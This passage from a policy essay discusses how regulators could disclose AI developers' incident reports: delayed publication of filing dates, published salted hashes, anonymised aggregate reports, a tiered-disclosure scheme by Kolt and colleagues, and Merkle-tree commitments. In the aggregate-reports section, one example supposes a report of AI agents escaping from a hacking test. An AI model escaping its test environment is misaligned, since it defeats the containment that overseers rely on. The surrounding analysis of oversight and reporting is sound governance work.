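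Regulators have good reason to keep instructions for making a pathogen secret, but much less reason to withhold the fact that a company filed a report, the date it arrived and whether it was on time. Publishing even those facts immediately could alert an attacker to an unfixed weakness, but that danger usually fades. A regulator could publish them after 90 days, with the power to extend the delay if the company hasn't fixed the problem.

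### Published hashes and aggregate reports

A public body could publish the salted hashes it receives, in regular batches with their arrival times. If a company later released a record and its salt, any reader could check that the record matched the published hash. The body also couldn't remove or backdate a receipt without contradicting the copies that readers had saved. But the public couldn't learn a record's contents from the list, and a developer could choose never to release an embarrassing one.

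Aggregate reports reveal something about the records' contents without naming anyone. Cal OES must produce annual totals on incidents from 2027, and California's Attorney General must produce an anonymised report on warnings from developers' employees. But there are so few large developers that details can identify one. If a report mentioned agents that escaped from a hacking test in July 2026, every informed reader would know that the developer was OpenAI. Officials could remove the month and the type of test, but that would make the report much less useful.

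Figures on reporting times would be safer to publish. If Cal OES added a discovery date to its form, it could publish the number of late reports and the median time from discovery to filing. Those figures would show, without describing any incident, whether the reporting system worked.

### Tiered disclosure

Kolt and colleagues propose that developers share different parts of what they know with different groups. They take developers' commercial worries seriously, and several of them worked at Google DeepMind when they wrote the proposal.

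| Information | Who would receive it |
|---|---|
| How the developer builds and deploys its models, including training runs, computing power and data | Government bodies only |
| Risks and harms, including test results, incidents and near misses | Government bodies, participating developers and independent experts |
| Safeguards and how the company manages risk | Government bodies, participating developers and independent experts |

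To prevent free-riding, developers would receive information only if they contributed their own. Other developers and outside experts might get anonymised versions of some reports, while governments that could keep the reports secure would get versions with names included. A developer could also share a finding with only one part of government, for example by sending evidence of biological dangers only to the officials who deal with them.

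Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. For example, a new method of making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a commercial advance, so it could belong in either the first or third row. They also accept that readers may be able to identify a developer from the tests it ran. The public appears in none of the rows, which is a bigger omission. Independent experts could partly make up for this, but only if they were free to say publicly that a regulator had ignored a warning. Each extra recipient also adds a way for a record to leak.

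Salted hashes would make tiered disclosure easier to check. On 3 March, the company could divide its record into four parts: the score, the test method, the judgement and the employee's name. It would salt and hash each part separately, combine the four hashes in a Merkle tree, and lodge the root that evening. In September it could show AISI all four parts, but give an outside expert only the score and the judgement, with the hashes of the other two. Both could confirm that the parts they saw belonged to the record of 3 March. The score means little without the test method, so the expert would still have to trust AISI about the method.
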